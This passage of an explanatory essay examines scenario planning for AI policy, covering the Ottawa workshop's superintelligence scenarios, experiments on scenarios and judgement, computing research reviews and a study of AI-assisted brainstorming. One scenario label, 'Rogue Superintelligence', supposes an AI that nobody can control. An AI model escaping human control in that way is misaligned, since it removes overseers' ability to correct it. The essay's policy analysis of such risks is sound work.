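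- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is very capable and mostly controllable, but might leap to AGI at any time.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- **Hyperpower:** one company or country controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue Superintelligence:** nobody can control it.

The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because they wanted to draw attention to neglected risks. Three of the five have superintelligence by 2030, but that share is not an estimate of how likely it is. They included controllable superintelligence even though they thought it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They left out any world that stays at AGI because they thought developers could run many fast copies of the first such system and soon get superintelligence. If they are right, the invented democracy's planners have made a serious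 mistake by having AGI arrive in 2036 without superintelligence following soon after in any of the four worlds.

The workshop's main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Much of this was already built into the choice of scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence in that time would justify having a plan, and this argument doesn't depend on the workshop.

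The scenarios contributed more where they exposed a dilemma. In Precarious Precipice, a country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind its rivals, while one that adopts it too quickly leaves critical systems exposed and hands over too many decisions to machines. No country can easily keep to a sensible level of adoption alone, because its competitors face the same pressure. The invented democracy could use this scenario to ask whether its rule about keeping hospital staff who can work without AI would survive if neighbouring countries dismissed such staff and used the savings to cut taxes.

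Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* uses the Ottawa exercise to argue for action, citing it alongside a call by more than 30 members of parliament and senators to make superintelligence a national security priority. The citation is evidence that the exercise reached people who write about policy, but showing that it changed policy would require finding a decision that Canadian officials made differently because of it.

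### What experiments have found

Psychologists and management researchers have tested parts of scenario planning. Paul Schoemaker's 1993 paper *Multiple Scenario Development* reports experiments in which business students estimated uncertain quantities by giving ranges they were confident would contain the answer. Working with scenarios generally led them to give wider ranges, which was encouraging because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Schoemaker argued that scenarios reduce overconfidence by means of another bias, the conjunction fallacy. A vivid story helps people take seriously possibilities that they had been too sure of themselves to consider.

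Widening ranges improves them only up to a point. If people say they are 90% sure of their ranges but the ranges contain the right answer only half the time, they should widen them. But a forecast of between zero and a million AI suppliers in 2050 would be useless, even though it would almost certainly be right. Testing the ranges requires comparing them with the true answers, which won't be available for decades for scenarios about 2050. Tetlock's finding that detailed stories can distort people's probabilities is another reason to be careful.

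Phadnis and colleagues studied experts instead of students and got different results. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), they report field experiments in which the experts judged investments before and after using scenarios. The scenarios didn't make the experts less confident overall. Experts judged an investment more favorably after seeing a scenario in which it was useful, and less favorably after seeing one in which it wasn't. After working through several scenarios, more of them chose flexible options.

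These results are closer to what a parliament needs because they concern decisions. But if each scenario pushes opinion towards whatever succeeds in it, whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of influence. An organiser who wanted public computing could include three scenarios with excellent open-weight models and one without. Flexibility also isn't always an improvement. It costs money, and the invented democracy's plan to switch to licensing did worse than a fixed plan when parliament misread the signs.

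General conclusions are hard to draw from such studies because people use the name "scenario planning" for very different procedures. For this reason, *Types of scenario planning and their effectiveness* (Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, 2023), a review of earlier reviews in the journal *Futures*, considers types and effectiveness together. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that scenario planning counters biases as "mixed", which seems fair. A parliament can reasonably expect scenarios to change how people see their options, but shouldn't assume that their judgement will improve.

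Evidence on backcasting is even thinner. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, in *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (2011), followed up Dutch exercises five to ten years later. They found that backcasting could lead to substantial further work, but not automatically. Follow-ups like this are a good way to find out whether anyone acted on an exercise, but without similar projects that didn't use backcasting, it is difficult to tell whether the method helped or whether determined people would have done the same work anyway.

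### Scenarios in computing research

Computer scientists increasingly use scenarios, but rarely to choose between policies. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich et al., 2025) reviews 59 papers published between January 2015 and January 2025. The number published each year rose from an average of two in 2015–2020 to 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the papers, all but one of them published in 2022 or later.

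The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to learn what people needed or valued. Another 12 helped marginalised groups imagine technologies they would want, ten encouraged ethical reflection, ten looked for threats, and five explored reactions to new inventions. One study of threats found that scenarios made AI harms much more concrete, and a participant asked why they hadn't thought this way before. The invented democracy could use similar methods to find out what its citizens want from AI before setting a target for 2050.

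However, many of these studies gave participants little control. In 21 of the 59, people only ranked, commented on or chose between options, and in 19 of those 21, experts alone had written the scenarios. Organisers of a public exercise should therefore report what participants could change as well as how many attended, since a small group that can rewrite the question may have more influence than a large group that can only choose between fixed options.

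Only two of the 59 papers used scenarios written by large language models. Abdelwahed and colleagues warn that such scenarios read smoothly but often become inconsistent and can include invented facts. Readers may miss these faults because the writing is fluent.

### AI as an assistant in the room

A more promising use of AI is to help a group that is doing its own thinking. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 participants, five with an AI tool and five without. Six workshops were about a chatbot companion, and four were about a system for monitoring patients and allocating kidneys for transplant. Participants listed benefits and risks, grouped them and suggested ways to reduce the risks. Most used a structured method, either tracing chains of consequences outwards from the technology or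 imagining how it would affect a particular person.

For the chatbot, groups with AI produced 242 ideas, 48% more than the 163 from groups without it. Raters found the ideas from the AI-assisted groups more plausible and easier to apply, but no more creative overall. For the kidney system, quality was mostly similar between the groups. Govers and colleagues report 22% more ideas there with AI, but their counts, 138 with AI and 98 without, give an increase of 41%. The 22% figure matches the increase in benefits alone.

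The raters worked in law or AI engineering, so they may have been poor judges of ideas about transplants. Each side had only three groups for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, so one unusually talkative group could account for much of a difference in the number of ideas. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so newer models might do better on specialised subjects.

How people used the tool may be more useful to organisers than the scores. An early version offered ideas automatically every few minutes, which participants found intrusive and patronising. They preferred to come up with their own ideas first and ask for help when stuck. They liked having the AI group their notes and find real incidents related to a risk. But when time was short, some became less critical of its suggestions.

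Human participants also thought of more risks that would affect whole systems or develop over a long time, while the AI mostly suggested faults in the technology itself. For an exercise about 2050, the human suggestions are harder to replace. Organisers could ask people to write privately, discuss their ideas, and only then use AI to look for gaps and inconsistencies. They should also mark which ideas came from the AI. The invented democracy has another reason to do this, because it rents its AI from the foreign firms whose contracts its scenarios are meant to test.

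In the chatbot workshops, participants who had used AI felt more confident about assessing risks than those who hadn't (an average of 3.8 out of 5 against 3.0). They were also more comfortable using or recommending the chatbot. They may have understood the risks better, or a long list of solutions may have reassured them. To find out which, an organiser should afterwards ask participants to find risks in an unfamiliar case without the tool, and compare their answers with those of people who never used it.

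Govers and colleagues considered backcasting for their experiment but chose other methods, so their results don't show whether AI would help people work back from a target. An AI could quickly check whether the dates in a path are possible, given how long each step takes. Judging whether a government would sign a treaty is harder, and people who have negotiated one are probably better placed to do it.

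### Four faults in a finished report

A reviewer who wasn't at the workshop can't judge the discussion, but can still find several serious faults in the report.

One possible flaw in a set of scenarios is that the authors plainly prefer one of the worlds. This is fine in a backcast, but in a stress test it makes policies look good because they fit the authors' hopes. Signs include a flattering name, a longer description, and a world in which every proposed policy works. The reviewer can remove the titles, show the worlds to ten people and ask which one the authors want. If eight choose the same world, the authors should describe who would be worse off in it and what could end it. The same test can show whether a set of deliberately frightening scenarios includes one that exists only to make the others look urgent.

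Another fault is that no policy changed. The reviewer should compare the list of policies from before the exercise with the final list. If they are identical, the exercise may have confirmed a good plan, but the authors should be able to name a result that would have made them change it. The Washington workshop's call to balance innovation with the public good fails this test, because it is hard to imagine a future in which the participants would recommend the opposite. The recommendation "Fund defences before licensing, because licensing fails if 200 organisations run the best systems" passes, because evidence about the number of organisations could overturn it.

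Paths also often depend on an unnamed actor. A reviewer can underline every sentence that begins with words such as "international cooperation will" or "society must" and ask who would have to act. The Ottawa recommendations identify the actors better than most. They say that avoiding the worst risks will probably take cooperation between all governments with authority over the leading AI companies, including the United States and China. If those powers refuse, the recommendations call for other governments to start building agreements that the holdouts could join later. The invented democracy would still have to decide which of its ministries should start, whom to approach, and what it could offer.

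The last fault is a missing indicator, or one too vague to use. "Monitor AI progress" fails because any news could count as progress and no particular news would require a response. A usable version might read, "In January 2031, the national statistics office will publish the number of organisations able to train a leading AI model and the prices that hospitals pay. If there are ten or fewer such organisations and prices have risen by more than 20%, parliament will vote on the licensing bill by June." The thresholds are invented, but a reviewer could check in July 2031 whether the vote took place.
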